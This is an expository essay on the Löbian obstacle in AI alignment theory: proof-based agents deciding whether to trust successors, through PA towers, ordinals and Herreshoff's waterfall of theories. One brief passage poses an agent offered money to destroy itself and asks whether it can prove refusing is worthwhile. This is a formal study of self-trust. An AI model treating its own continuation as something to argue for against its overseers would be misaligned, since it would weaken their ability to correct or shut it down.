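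Quirrell will make the player self-destruct if he can. A program is therefore unsafe if it can start a finite sequence in which each program doubles down on the next until the last one self-destructs. All other programs are safe. Fallenstein deliberately left out whether a new program is better than the old one, so that the only decision is whether to accept the new one.

The contestants use a series of theories. PA(0) is Peano arithmetic. PA(1) is PA(0) with an extra axiom for every C: "if PA(0) proves C, then C". In general, PA(n+1) is PA(n) with the axioms "if PA(n) proves C, then C". The program AI(n) uses PA(n) to decide whether to accept a program p:

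```
AI(n)(p):
    look at the first N theorems of PA(n)
    if one of them is "p is safe": double down
    otherwise: take the winnings
```

Here N is some enormous fixed number. AI(7) accepts AI(6), because PA(7) has a short proof that AI(6) is safe:

1. AI(6) never self-destructs, since its code has no such instruction.
2. AI(6) doubles down on p only if PA(6) proves that p is safe.
3. If PA(6) proves that p is safe, then p is safe, by the axioms that PA(7) adds to PA(6).
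4. So AI(6) is safe.

When Quirrell shows AI(7) a copy of itself, step 3 would have to read "if PA(7) proves that p is safe, then p is safe", but PA(7) does not have that axiom.

The agent also cannot derive the missing statement for every program p. By Löb's theorem, it can derive the statement only for programs that it already proves safe.

However, AI(7) searches only N theorems. Because this search is finite, PA(7) can in principle list every program that AI(7) accepts, combine the proofs that each is safe, and conclude that AI(7) is safe. But this proof repeats the entire search, and as Fallenstein remarks about a similar case, we shouldn't expect to find it among those N theorems. So the limit on the search doesn't let AI(7) approve a copy of itself unless there is a much shorter proof.

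Suppose the player accepts AI(7), and Quirrell then offers the rest in descending order. AI(7) accepts AI(6), AI(6) accepts AI(5), and so on until AI(1) accepts AI(0), which brings the score to 256. AI(0) may still accept a program simple enough for PA to check directly, such as one that takes the winnings whatever it is shown, but it has no grounds for accepting another program of its own kind.

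### Climbing higher before the descent

The player could start with AI(1,000,000,000) instead of AI(7), which would allow a billion rewrites. So the tower of theories PA(0), PA(1), PA(2) and so on is enough if we know in advance how many generations we need. But every rewrite uses up a level, however trivial the change, and the designer has to choose the number of levels at the start.

Logicians can extend the tower using ordinals, which continue the counting sequence past all the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω. PA(ω) contains the axioms of every PA(n) with n finite. PA(ω+1) adds "if PA(ω) proves C, then C", and the construction continues in the same way as long as a program can still recognise the axioms.

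AI(ω) can accept AI(n) for any finite n, because PA(ω) contains the axioms of PA(n+1). But the parent has to choose a particular n for its child. If it picks n = 1,000,000,000,000, there can be at most a trillion more generations after that child. AI(ω+1) can put this choice off for one generation by accepting AI(ω) as its child. AI(ω+ω) can put it off for any finite number of generations, but it must fix that number when it chooses its child.

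Each child must have a smaller ordinal than its parent, and there is no infinite descending sequence of ordinals. Every line of descent therefore reaches 0 after finitely many steps, however large the first ordinal is. Starting with a larger ordinal allows the length of the line to be decided later.

### What a weaker child loses

A child lower in the tower cannot prove everything its parent can. Goodstein sequences give an example. To find the second term of the sequence that starts at 4, we write 4 in powers of 2, as 2², replace every 2 with a 3 to get 3³ = 27, and subtract 1 to get 26. For the third term, we write 26 in powers of 3, as 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, replace every 3 with a 4, and subtract 1 to get 41. If an exponent is larger than the base, we write it in powers of that base too. The next terms are 60, 83 and 109.

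The sequence that starts at 3 is short: 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that starts at 4 grows for a long time but also reaches 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that PA cannot prove this.

PA comes close. Let Z(n) be "the sequence that starts at n reaches 0". PA proves Z(n) for each ordinary number n. A uniform recipe produces these proofs, and PA can verify that the recipe works, so PA proves "for every n, □Z(n)", which means that PA can prove every case. But it does not prove "for every n, Z(n)", because it can't infer the cases from their provability. PA(1) can make that inference, provided that we let the C in its axioms contain a variable, so that one axiom covers every value of n.

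Suppose a ticket machine takes a number from each customer, computes the Goodstein sequence that starts with that number, and prints a ticket when the sequence reaches 0. The goal is that every customer eventually gets a ticket. A proof-gated agent that uses PA(1) can prove that switching on the machine achieves this goal. Its child, which uses PA, could prove that any one customer whose number it knew would get a ticket, but not that all possible customers would, so it would leave the machine off. The child is less able than its parent, though no more dangerous, and each later generation loses ability in the same way.

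### Three demands that cause the problem

The obstacle appears because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted three things at once: the parent should not have to predict exactly what the child will do, the child should reason the same way the parent does, and building an agent should be treated like any other action.

If the parent could predict the child's every action, it could check each one and would not need line 3, as Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments on Fallenstein's post. But such a parent can't build anything cleverer than itself, and he was interested in an agent building another with more memory and faster processors. He later proposed the rule that the child's actions and sensor readings should not appear outside quantifiers in the parent's proof. The parent may reason about "every action b that the child takes", but not about individual named actions. He called this the Vingean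 Principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

Yudkowsky argued that a parent that checks its child case by case can only check a child far smaller than itself. The parent must cover every combination of sensor reading, action and state of the world. Even if we count only sensor readings, a parent that can examine a billion cases can handle a child with about 30 bits of input, and doubling the number of cases it can examine adds only one bit.

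The parent can approve a child that it can't predict if a simple filter blocks everything except a fixed list of harmless actions, because it then only needs to check the list and the filter. But the child can then never use its greater knowledge to establish that an unlisted action is also harmless, and the ability to do that is one of the main reasons for building a cleverer child.

The sequence tiles because each child must reason like its parent. The reference page *tiling agents* describes agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn. This pattern doesn't repeat if each version has to believe less mathematics than the one before. A parent can easily build AI(6), or a thermostat, if the child doesn't have to reason like its parent.

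If we treat building an agent as an ordinary action, we can't use the simplest fix, which is to add a clause to the agent's code that permits exact copies. Yudkowsky objected that such a clause covers an agent rewriting its own program, but not building the same agent out of transistors found in the environment. The agent's trust in a program would then depend on where that program ran.

The Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself when it proves that the change would increase its expected reward. It compares the new code directly with the old, which avoids some of the Löbian difficulties. But one commenter on *AI reflection problem* noted that it would turn itself into agents that it would refuse to build by any other means.

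An agent without a special clause has no more reason to trust its future self than to trust a copy. In the debate over the 2013 paper, one participant described an agent offered $10 to destroy itself. If the agent cannot prove that its continued operation will lead to anything good, it cannot prove that refusing is worthwhile. The obstacle therefore affects agents that only plan ahead as well as those that make copies.

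This argument assumes that the agent insists on proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but add that he gave no positive result. But Fallenstein told Muehlhauser that similar self-referential arguments also cause trouble for simple-minded ways of reasoning with probabilities.

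### Could the agent recognise itself?

A program can contain its own source code, by the trick used in quines. So it could check whether each program Quirrell shows it exactly matches its own code, double down if it does, and take the winnings if it doesn't. This program is easy to prove safe and will accept itself forever, but it rejects every improvement.

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, proposed a more flexible version in the comments on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. His program has a parameter n, which sets both the theory it uses and how many theorems it examines. It accepts a program p if it can prove two things for every program q: that p does not self-destruct when shown q, and that if p accepts q, then some version of his program, possibly with a larger n, also accepts q. The n = 3 version can therefore accept the n = 4 version, or one with a vastly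 larger n. The proof is trivial, because if the n = 4 version accepts q, then some version accepts q.

This works because the program proves only that p would accept nothing its own family would reject, and never tries to prove that its theory is trustworthy. The drawback is that it can approve only programs that stay within this limit. Fallenstein thought the restriction severe for an agent that wants to build something better than itself, since a better agent will sometimes do things the original would not. But Fallenstein also granted that a sequence of versions with growing n might keep improving, and told Wei Dai that the proposal had left room for doubt about whether such methods could solve the real problem.

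Wei Dai also suggested that updateless decision theory might already deal with the issue. An updateless agent chooses a complete mapping from inputs to actions, and it evaluates each mapping by assuming that all its copies will implement it too. It therefore never has to prove from scratch that a copy will behave well. Yudkowsky replied that this requires the parent to know the child's strategy in advance.

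Another commenter answered that well, at least for self-recognition. Suppose Quirrell encrypts each program with a key that takes longer to compute in every round, and gives later programs more time. An early program can't work out what its distant successors will decide, because it doesn't have time to decrypt what they will see. But it can still check that the next program is equivalent to itself, and accept it without predicting its decisions. The remaining objection is that an agent limited to accepting its equivalents, or programs that accept no more than its own family does, can't approve a child with a new way of reaching the goal.

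Wei Dai made a similar proposal on a mailing list about seven years before *AI reflection problem*, in which the parent proves that its theory and the child's prove exactly the same sentences. If both use T, this is a tautology. But it shows only that the child is as trustworthy as the parent, and the parent has no proof of its own trustworthiness.

We might relax the rule to let the agent do b if T proves "if T is consistent, then doing b achieves G". According to a commenter on the post, the agent could then copy its theorem prover but not the relaxed rule. A child with that rule acts, in effect, on proofs in T plus the axiom "T is consistent". To trust those proofs, the parent needs at least the consistency of this stronger theory, which does not follow from the consistency of T.

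An even more tempting idea is to let the agent assume that it is safe. One commenter on Fallenstein's game proposed a program a that accepts p if it finds a PA-proof, up to some length limit, of "if a is safe, then p is safe". He withdrew it because he couldn't prove that a was safe, and wondered whether it was. In fact it is unsafe if the limit is large enough:

1. Suppose PA has a short proof that a is unsafe.
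2. PA then also has a short proof of "if a is safe, then d is safe", where d is a program that always self-destructs, because the first half is provably false.
3. So a doubles down on d, which makes a unsafe.

A short proof that a is unsafe would therefore make a unsafe. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists once the limit on proof length is large enough, and a then hands control to a program that self-destructs.

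### Could one part stay fixed?

An agent can modify itself while leaving one part fixed. A commenter on *AI reflection problem* suggested a design with two programs. The object-level program O controls how the agent acts on the world, and at first it does nothing. The meta-level program M searches for a proof that some other program would have higher expected utility than O, and replaces O with that program whenever it finds one. Nothing ever rewrites M. The commenter argued that this design gives up little speed, because if a fully self-modifying machine would spend a century finding its first good rewrite, M can spend the same century making O self-modifying.

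M can find ordinary speed-ups for O. To replace a slow sorting routine, it only has to prove that the new one returns the same lists in less time, and Löb's theorem is no obstacle to that proof. The difficulty returns if the best candidate for O is itself an agent that acts on proofs. M would then have to show that the candidate's proofs lead to good actions, and if both use the same theory, M faces the same problem as in line 3. Leaving M alone protects M, but doesn't help it evaluate a candidate that reasons as M does.

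The commenter also admitted that O might accidentally destroy the hardware M runs on, because the design treats programs as if they existed outside the world they act on. Another reader asked whether fixing this would force M to reason about itself after all. It would, because M would have to consider what O might do to it. A fixed meta-level is a reasonable restriction if something else prevents O from interfering with M, but the proof rule doesn't provide that protection.

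### Could every rewrite carry its own proof?

Steinhardt thought the agent should just require every proposed rewrite to come with a proof that it is safe. The agent chooses its own designs, so it can stick to those that are easy to verify. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions and list, for each region, every region the new program might move to next. A computer can then check whether any path leads to a bad region. The list may include moves that never happen, in which case the agent will reject some safe programs. Steinhardt considered this a small loss, since such methods have been very successful with complicated software.

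Fallenstein replied that the problem arises from requiring a proof for every rewrite. We expect an agent with this policy to be safe because it accepts only rewrites that it has proved safe, and what it has proved is true. To approve a successor with the same policy, the agent would need to make the same argument, which Löb's theorem rules out. Fallenstein had in mind the millionth AI in a sequence, designed by the 999,999th on principles that the first AI could not understand. The first AI cannot list the regions that such a program might move between, so it can only argue from how the program came about.

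Steinhardt still wanted a concrete system that the obstacle would stop, and said that his experience of verifying programs suggested it would not stop one. Fallenstein could offer only formal toy models, because nobody could write down a realistic self-rewriting AI of the kind in question. Steinhardt's method is enough for rewrites whose effects the agent can bound in advance, but it does not help with a successor whose safety depends on proofs that the successor has yet to find.

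There is a way to ask for a different proof. In the comments on Fallenstein's post, a reader suggested calling a program "quasi-safe" if it does not self-destruct now, PA proves that it won't after one step, PA proves that PA proves that it won't after two steps, and so on. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, returned to this idea, suggesting that basic tiling works if the agent proves that there will be safety proofs in the future, instead of proving safety directly. One way to make it precise is to use the diagonal lemma to define a property Q that refers to itself:

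> Q(p) holds exactly when p never self-destructs and, for every q that p accepts, PA proves Q(q).

Suppose an agent accepts q only after finding a PA-proof of Q(q). It never self-destructs, and PA proves Q(q) for every q it accepts, so the agent itself has property Q. PA can prove this in a few lines from the agent's code. With a reasonable search bound, the agent therefore accepts a copy of itself, and the copy accepts another. This argument doesn't require inferring Q(q) from "PA proves Q(q)".

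Someone who believes that PA is sound can reason from outside PA that whatever each program in the line proves is true, and conclude that none of them will ever self-destruct. The agent can't draw this conclusion, because it has proved that its child will require the right kind of proof before acting, but not that such a proof guarantees safety.

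## Can each agent in an endless line trust the next?

AI(7), AI(6) and their descendants run out of theories because their numbers count down. Marcello Herreshoff found a design in which the numbers count up. Agent 0 reasons in a theory T₀ and builds agent 1, which reasons in T₁ and builds agent 2, and so on. Each theory proves that the next one is sound, and since there is no largest number, the line never has to end. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, calls this design Marcello's waterfall.

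In the simplest version of the waterfall, every theory is inconsistent, even though Löb's theorem may seem not to apply because no theory in the line has an axiom saying that its own proofs can be trusted. Herreshoff's repair makes the theories consistent, but every agent in the line then holds a false belief.

### The naive waterfall

The simplest definition is:

> Tₙ consists of PA and, for every formula C, the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves C, then C".

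This defines T₀ in terms of T₁, T₁ in terms of T₂, and so on, without reaching a starting point. The diagonal lemma solves this by supplying a single formula that describes the axioms of all the theories at once. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that only one sequence of theories fits such a definition.

To see that these theories are inconsistent, let K be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent".

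1. Suppose PA proves K.
2. Each Tₙ contains PA, so it proves "Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1".
3. Each Tₙ also has the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".
4. So each Tₙ proves 0 = 1, which makes K true.

This argument also works inside PA, so PA proves □K → K. By Löb's theorem, PA proves K, and since PA is sound, K is true.

Sawin's result gives another way to show that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. If Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, it proves every C, so the axioms of Tₙ yield every C and Tₙ is inconsistent too. A sequence of inconsistent theories therefore fits the definition. By Sawin's result, only one sequence fits, so it must be this one.

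A similar thing happens with truth in Yablo's paradox, an endless list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are false. If one of them is true, all the later ones are false. But then the next sentence is also true, because every sentence after it is false. So no sentence can be true. But if they are all false, each one is true, because all the later ones are false. The list is paradoxical even though none of the sentences refers to itself.

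The argument about K used only one added axiom from each theory, which amounts to "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent", so it also rules out lines with weaker axioms. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit the general result to Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay. If a program can list a sequence of theories that extend PA, and PA proves that each theory proves the next one consistent, then the theories are not all consistent. The three logicians also found a computable sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent, although PA cannot prove this about the whole sequence at once.

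### A condition that PA can check only case by case

Herreshoff's repair uses this loophole. It relies on ZF, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. ZF proves that PA is consistent but, if it is consistent itself, cannot prove its own consistency. Let ψ(n) be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". The repaired definition is:

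> Tₙ consists of PA and, for every formula C, the axiom "if ψ(n) holds and Tₙ₊₁ proves C, then C".

Each ψ(n) is a bounded claim, so if it is true, PA can prove it by calculation. If ZF is consistent, as the rest of the construction assumes, every ψ(n) is true, and PA proves each one separately. ψ(n) alone is enough to remove the condition from Tₙ's axioms, so Tₙ still proves "if Tₙ₊₁ proves C, then C" for every C.

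However, "for every n, ψ(n)" is the claim that ZF is consistent. ZF proves everything that PA proves, so if PA proved this claim, ZF would prove its own consistency.

The argument about K now fails at step 3. To conclude that every theory in the line is inconsistent, PA would have to prove that every Tₙ can remove its condition, which requires proving "for every n, PA proves ψ(n)". PA cannot prove this either. If it could, ZF could too. ZF also proves that PA is consistent, and a consistent PA never proves a false ψ(n), because PA can disprove any false ψ(n) by calculation. ZF could therefore prove that every ψ(n) is true, and so prove its own consistency.

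It is therefore not enough that PA can prove the condition ψ(n) for each number n but not in general. The Goodstein claim Z(n), that the sequence starting at n reaches 0, has this property. But PA also proves "for every n, PA proves Z(n)", so the contradiction would return if Z(n) replaced ψ(n).

### What the agents gain

A parent that reasons in Tₙ can now complete the five-line proof. The step that was blocked before goes from "the child has proved that doing b achieves G" to "if the child does b, then G". If the child reasons in Tₙ₊₁, this step is a theorem of Tₙ for every action b, so the parent does not have to predict which action the child will choose. The child can approve its own child in the same way.

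The later agents also keep most of their mathematical strength. Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, so when Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, it proves that PA is sound. PA(1) adds this same claim to PA, and it is enough to show that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, so every agent in the line would switch on the ticket machine. Tₙ₊₁ also proves the axioms of PA(1), so Tₙ proves that PA(1) is sound and therefore proves the axioms of PA(2). Repeating the argument shows that Tₙ proves the axioms of PA(k) for every finite k.

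Each theory is still slightly weaker than the one before it. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, and also that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. So T₀ contains all the other theories. But agent 0 needs to vouch only for T₁, which it can do even though it cannot vouch for T₀. This answers the objection that the waterfall could never have been useful because any computable sequence of theories collapses into a single theory like T₀.

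The waterfall does not let an agent trust an exact copy of itself. Agent 5, for example, can approve agent 6 but not another agent 5. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own code, which *Vingean Reflection* counts as a defect. An agent also cannot trust its ancestors. If T₁ proved that T₀ was sound, then T₀, which contains T₁, would prove its own soundness and so be inconsistent. An agent can therefore take an action because it saw a descendant choose it, but not because it saw a copy or a parent choose it.

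### Following a contradiction down the line

Blocking one route to a contradiction does not show that there are no others. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ruled them out by supposing that T₀ contains a contradiction and asking where it came from. Their proof uses PA extended with a predicate for arithmetical truth. ZF would also work, because it can define which sentences of arithmetic are true.

1. Suppose T₀ has a proof of 0 = 1. Its last line is false, so it has a first false line.
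2. The axioms of PA are true, and the rules of logic never lead from true lines to a false one. The first false line must therefore be an added axiom, "if ψ(0) holds and T₁ proves C, then C", for some C.
3. For this axiom to be false, ψ(0) must be true, T₁ must prove C, and C must be false.
4. T₁ now has a proof with a false last line. By the same reasoning, ψ(1) is true and T₂ also proves something false.
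5. By induction, every theory in the line has a proof with a false line, and ψ(n) is true for every n. So ZF is consistent.

ZF therefore proves "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove that too, by verifying T₀'s proof of a contradiction, and so ZF would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too, and so are the later theories, because T₀ contains them all.

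A comment on *Waterfall Truth Predicates* credits a shorter argument to Jacob Hilton. Working in ZF, suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. Then ψ(n) is false, so the added axioms of Tₙ have no effect and Tₙ proves only what PA proves. Tₙ₋₁ is PA with the axioms "if PA proves C, then C", which is PA(1). Tₙ₋₂ is PA(2), and so on up to T₀, which is PA(n). ZF proves that all of these theories are consistent, so it proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". This is logically equivalent to the result of the longer proof, and the rest of the argument is the same.

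If ZF were inconsistent, the waterfall would be the earlier tower of theories, with PA(n) at the top and PA at the bottom, and all its axioms would be true. If ZF is consistent, the waterfall has no bottom, and some of its axioms are false.

### The belief that ZF is inconsistent

Let X be "ZF is inconsistent", that is, "ψ(n) fails for some n". Every theory in the waterfall proves X. To show this, let Y be the sentence "every Tₙ proves X".

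1. Suppose PA proves Y.
2. Each Tₙ contains PA, so it proves "Tₙ₊₁ proves X".
3. Tₙ has the axiom "if ψ(n) holds and Tₙ₊₁ proves X, then X". So it proves ψ(n) → X.
4. If ψ(n) fails, then X is true by definition. So Tₙ also proves "not ψ(n) → X".
5. One of the two cases must hold, so Tₙ proves X. This is true for every n, so Y is true.

PA can follow these steps, so it proves □Y → Y. By Löb's theorem PA proves Y, and Y is therefore true.

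So the chain of false lines in the consistency proof actually occurs. T₁ proves X, and X is false, so the axiom of T₀ that passes from "T₁ proves X" to X is also false. The same is true of T₁ and T₂, and so on without end. Each theory proves X only by relying on the next theory's proof of X.

The derivation used nothing specific to ZF, so whatever condition replaces ψ(n), every Tₙ proves that the condition fails for some number. If the condition always holds, every theory proves something false, and if it fails somewhere, the line of trust breaks there. If ψ(n) were "n does not code a contradiction in PA", each theory would prove that PA is inconsistent. Since each also proves that PA is sound, they would all be inconsistent. The condition must therefore concern a theory, such as ZF, that is too strong for any theory in the line to prove consistent.

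T₀ therefore has no standard model, just like the theory that adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA. In every model of T₀, the number that codes the contradiction in ZF is one of the extra elements.

If agent 0 watches a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, it expects the machine to stop, though the machine runs forever. The agent can prove the machine won't stop at 1,000, or at any other number it has time to check, so it never finds evidence against its belief.

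Agent 0 can repeat the shorter consistency argument, starting from its belief that ψ(n) fails for some n, and conclude that some Tₙ proves only what PA proves. An agent with that theory could not approve a successor of its own kind, so Agent 0 expects trust in its line to run out, as it does in AI(7)'s line, after some number of generations that it cannot name. For any particular generation, it can prove by calculation that trust has not run out yet, and in reality trust never does. Adding "ZF is consistent" to T₀ would not fix the agent's mistake, because it would make the theory inconsistent.

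### Is the price worth paying?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented the waterfall as a technical way round the obstacle, not as the reasoning system of a real agent, and wrote that it left the underlying puzzles of rational coherence "only partially addressed". Every theory in the line proves that PA is sound, so the agents' trust never falls below a fixed minimum, which is an improvement on the descending tower. But T₀ is unsound, so a proof in it guarantees that the goal will be met only for some forms of goal. *Vingean Reflection* adds that agents in the line may put off their goal forever, each leaving it to the next.

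Logicians had already studied such sequences for their own sake. Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, contrasted them with ascending towers, where we start from a theory we accept and repeatedly reflect on it. Visser wrote that descending sequences "rest on presumption", because each theory includes the claim that the next is trustworthy and the sequence never reaches a foundation. Łełyk and Walsh reproduce Visser's main example in a version that also uses the absence of a contradiction in ZF as its condition.

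A cleverer definition could not have avoided the false belief. A Σ2 claim has the form "from some step on, a checkable condition always holds", such as "the lever is eventually left alone for good". A theory is Σ2-sound if every Σ2 claim it proves is true. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, developed a method for ruling out descending sequences. Applied here, it shows that no program can list an endless sequence of Σ2-sound theories in which each proves the next to be Σ2-sound.

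In outline, let D be the claim that such a sequence exists. Removing the first theory from such a sequence leaves another sequence of the same kind. The removed theory proves that the first theory in the remaining sequence is Σ2-sound. It is also consistent with the other facts that make the remaining sequence an example of D, so it is consistent with D. Thus D implies that D is consistent with basic arithmetic, and by Gödel's second theorem, D must be false.

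In the waterfall, each theory proves that everything the next one proves is true, including Σ2 claims. If any theory in the line were Σ2-sound, what it proves about the next theory's Σ2 claims would be true, so the next theory would be Σ2-sound too, and so would all later ones. This is impossible, so every theory in a computable line with full trust proves something false.

An endless line of true theories is possible only with less trust. In Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, which reports joint work with Christiano, Tₙ has one added axiom: "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". A variant of Hilton's argument shows that all these theories are consistent, so the added axioms are true and the theories are sound. An agent can use them to approve its successors if its goal is a safety claim, such as "the lever is never pulled".

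These theories also lose strength very slowly. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which is roughly how far along the ordinals it can justify induction. Along Fallenstein's line of theories, these ordinals never rise and cannot fall infinitely often, so they eventually stop changing. Fallenstein conjectured that they all equal PA's ordinal from the start, but had not had time to check.

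A line of this kind can support somewhat more trust than that. In *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, Walsh (2021) reports a computable sequence of theories in which each theory proves only true eventuality claims and proves that the next theory also proves only true ones. The limit on trust therefore falls between claims that "this will happen at some time" and claims that "from some time on, this will always hold". However, all known endless descending sequences consist of artificial theories that logicians built with self-reference and similar tricks. The theories that mathematicians use in practice seem to allow no endless descent, and Walsh describes the question of why as a major open problem in logic. An agent in an endless line would therefore probably have to reason in a theory designed for the purpose.

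## Which proofs can be relied on if the theory is consistent but false?

The agents in Herreshoff's waterfall are wrong about ZF, but they may still be right about whether a valve will open by step 1,000. Their theories are consistent, and consistency alone rules out some kinds of false theorem, depending on what it would take to refute them.

### What a consistent theory cannot get wrong

Let T be any consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, whether or not its other axioms are true. Suppose C is a false bounded claim, such as "the register holds 7 at step 1,000" when it holds 6. Like PA, T disproves C by carrying out the computation. Since T is consistent, it does not also prove C.

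A similar argument works for safety claims, even though they cover infinitely many steps. Suppose T proves that nobody ever pulls a certain lever, but somebody pulls it at step 412.

1. T proves "for every n, nobody pulls the lever at step n".
2. Putting 412 for n, T proves "nobody pulls the lever at step 412".
3. This is a false bounded claim, so T also proves "somebody pulls the lever at step 412".
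4. T is therefore inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

If a safety claim is false, it fails at some particular number, and T can check that number. T's false axioms may let it prove false theorems, but they cannot prevent this check.

The converse is also true, because an inconsistent theory proves 0 = 1, which is a false bounded claim. So a theory of this kind is consistent exactly when it proves no false safety claim. *Inconsistency of P* (Eskew, 2011) quotes the philosopher Panu Raatikainen stating this equivalence in a discussion of Chaitin machines. A Chaitin machine is a program that searches a theory's theorems for a claim of the form "no program shorter than c symbols prints the number m" and prints the first such m it finds. If c is large enough, the program is shorter than c symbols, so by printing m it refutes the claim it found. That claim is a safety claim, because it says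 that certain programs never do something. A consistent theory therefore proves no claim of this form for that c, although the claim is true of all but finitely many numbers.

PA can formalize the argument about the lever, so it proves "if T is consistent, every safety claim that T proves is true". This is why an agent in Fallenstein's line of sound theories can approve a successor when its goal G is a safety claim. If "the child does b" is a bounded claim, then "the child does b → G" is also a safety claim, because a counterexample would consist of the child doing b and a particular step at which G fails. The parent can therefore trust the child's proof of it. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world", in a setting where a finite computation can settle whether the world has survived up to a given time.

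### Goals with a deadline

Now suppose the agent is in a closed, deterministic, computable world. Nothing enters from outside, and a program that includes the agent can calculate each state from the one before. The agent finds a proof in T of "the agent does b → G by step 1,000" and does b.

If the goal were not met by step 1,000, T would prove both this and that the agent did b, by computing a finite run of the world. Together with the agent's proof, these two facts would make T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the goal is met by step 1,000, even if one of T's axioms is "PA is inconsistent".

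We can therefore rely on agents in the waterfall for goals like this. Agent 0 may build agent 1 after proving in T₀ that the registers will hold the right numbers by step 1,000. That conclusion is true even if the proof uses one of T₀'s false axioms.

The guarantee assumes that T describes the world correctly. Suppose somebody mistakenly gives T the axiom "the agent writes (3, 5) → first = 2 and second = 6" in the two-register example. T is still consistent, because arithmetic can refute a false claim about what a given program does but not one about which program the world runs. The agent may now write 3 and 5 and miss its goal.

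### A machine that never stops

Eventuality claims have no such protection. Let F be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", the consistent but false theory from the first section. Let M be a machine that, once somebody starts it, checks the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops if it finds one that codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. An agent that reasons in F has the goal that M stops, and its only available action is to start M. It soon finds this proof:

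```
1. Some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1           axiom of F
2. The agent starts M → M checks every number in
   turn until it finds one that codes such a proof M's program
3. The agent starts M → M stops at some step       from 1 and 2
```

The agent starts M and waits forever. It has followed its rule, and if it looks for a proof that it has succeeded, it will find one. An agent with the same goal that reasons in PA would do nothing, because PA is sound and so does not prove that M will stop.

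If the goal is instead "M stops within 1,000 steps of its start", the agent would start M only if it found an F-proof that doing so achieves this goal. But F also proves, by going through the 1,000 steps, that M is still running at the end of them, so such a proof would make F inconsistent. Since F is consistent, the agent finds no such proof and does nothing when it reaches its search bound. An agent reasoning in PA would do the same.

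A deadline of 10¹⁰⁰ steps gives the same result. Nobody could carry out that computation, but the argument only requires that a proof of its outcome exists.

### Every case proved and the general claim denied

For each number n, F proves "M has not stopped by step n", but it also proves "M stops at some step". This makes F ω-inconsistent, meaning that for some property P, it proves each of P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, but also proves that some number lacks P. A theory is ω-consistent if there is no such property. Gödel introduced ω-consistency for his first incompleteness theorem, and J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that ordinary consistency was enough.

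F is consistent in the ordinary sense, because a proof has finitely many lines and so can use only finitely many of these cases. If M is still running at step one billion, it might stop later. A proof would have to rule out every step at once to contradict "M stops at some step". The maths blogger Yan Sheng describes this kind of theory as proving that a number exists without being able to exhibit one.

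PA itself also proves every case, but it leaves the general claim undecided. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) explains that PA can even prove that it proves every case. For any number n, if n does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1, PA can show this by calculation. If n does code one, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that n does not code one. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "for every n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1".

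Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some formal system could always infer a general claim from "every case is provable". Weaver's argument shows that no consistent theory can do this if it contains PA and a program can list its axioms, because a theory that could would prove its own consistency. The argument does not apply to the waterfall's condition ψ(n), because a contradiction in ZF would not make PA prove everything.

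In every model of F, M stops at a nonstandard step. No amount of waiting reaches such a step, so a goal "met at a nonstandard time" is never met. This differs from stopping very late, because a long enough wait would reach even step 10¹⁰⁰, which is too late for any practical purpose.

### Deadlines that only describe a number

The deadline of 1,000 steps works because it is a particular number, written as a numeral. A deadline can also be given by a description, such as "by the step at which a contradiction in ZF appears". If ZF is consistent, there is no such step, so the description sets no time limit.

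Suppose a program makes a payment at the first step whose number codes a contradiction in ZF. Every theory in the waterfall proves that there is such a step, so T₀ proves "the agent runs this program → the payment arrives by the step at which a contradiction in ZF appears". If agent 0's goal is for the payment to arrive by that step, it runs the program. But the step does not exist, so neither the payment nor its deadline ever arrives, and the payment is never late.

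This deadline has two readings. The first is that a contradiction appears at some step and the payment has arrived by then. This is an eventuality claim, and T₀ proves it although it is false. The second is that, for every n, if a contradiction appears at step n, then the payment has arrived by step n. This is a safety claim, so a consistent theory proves it only if it is true. It is true here, but only because no contradiction ever appears, so it does not guarantee that the payment will arrive. The two readings are equivalent in T₀ because T₀ proves that a contradiction appears at some step.

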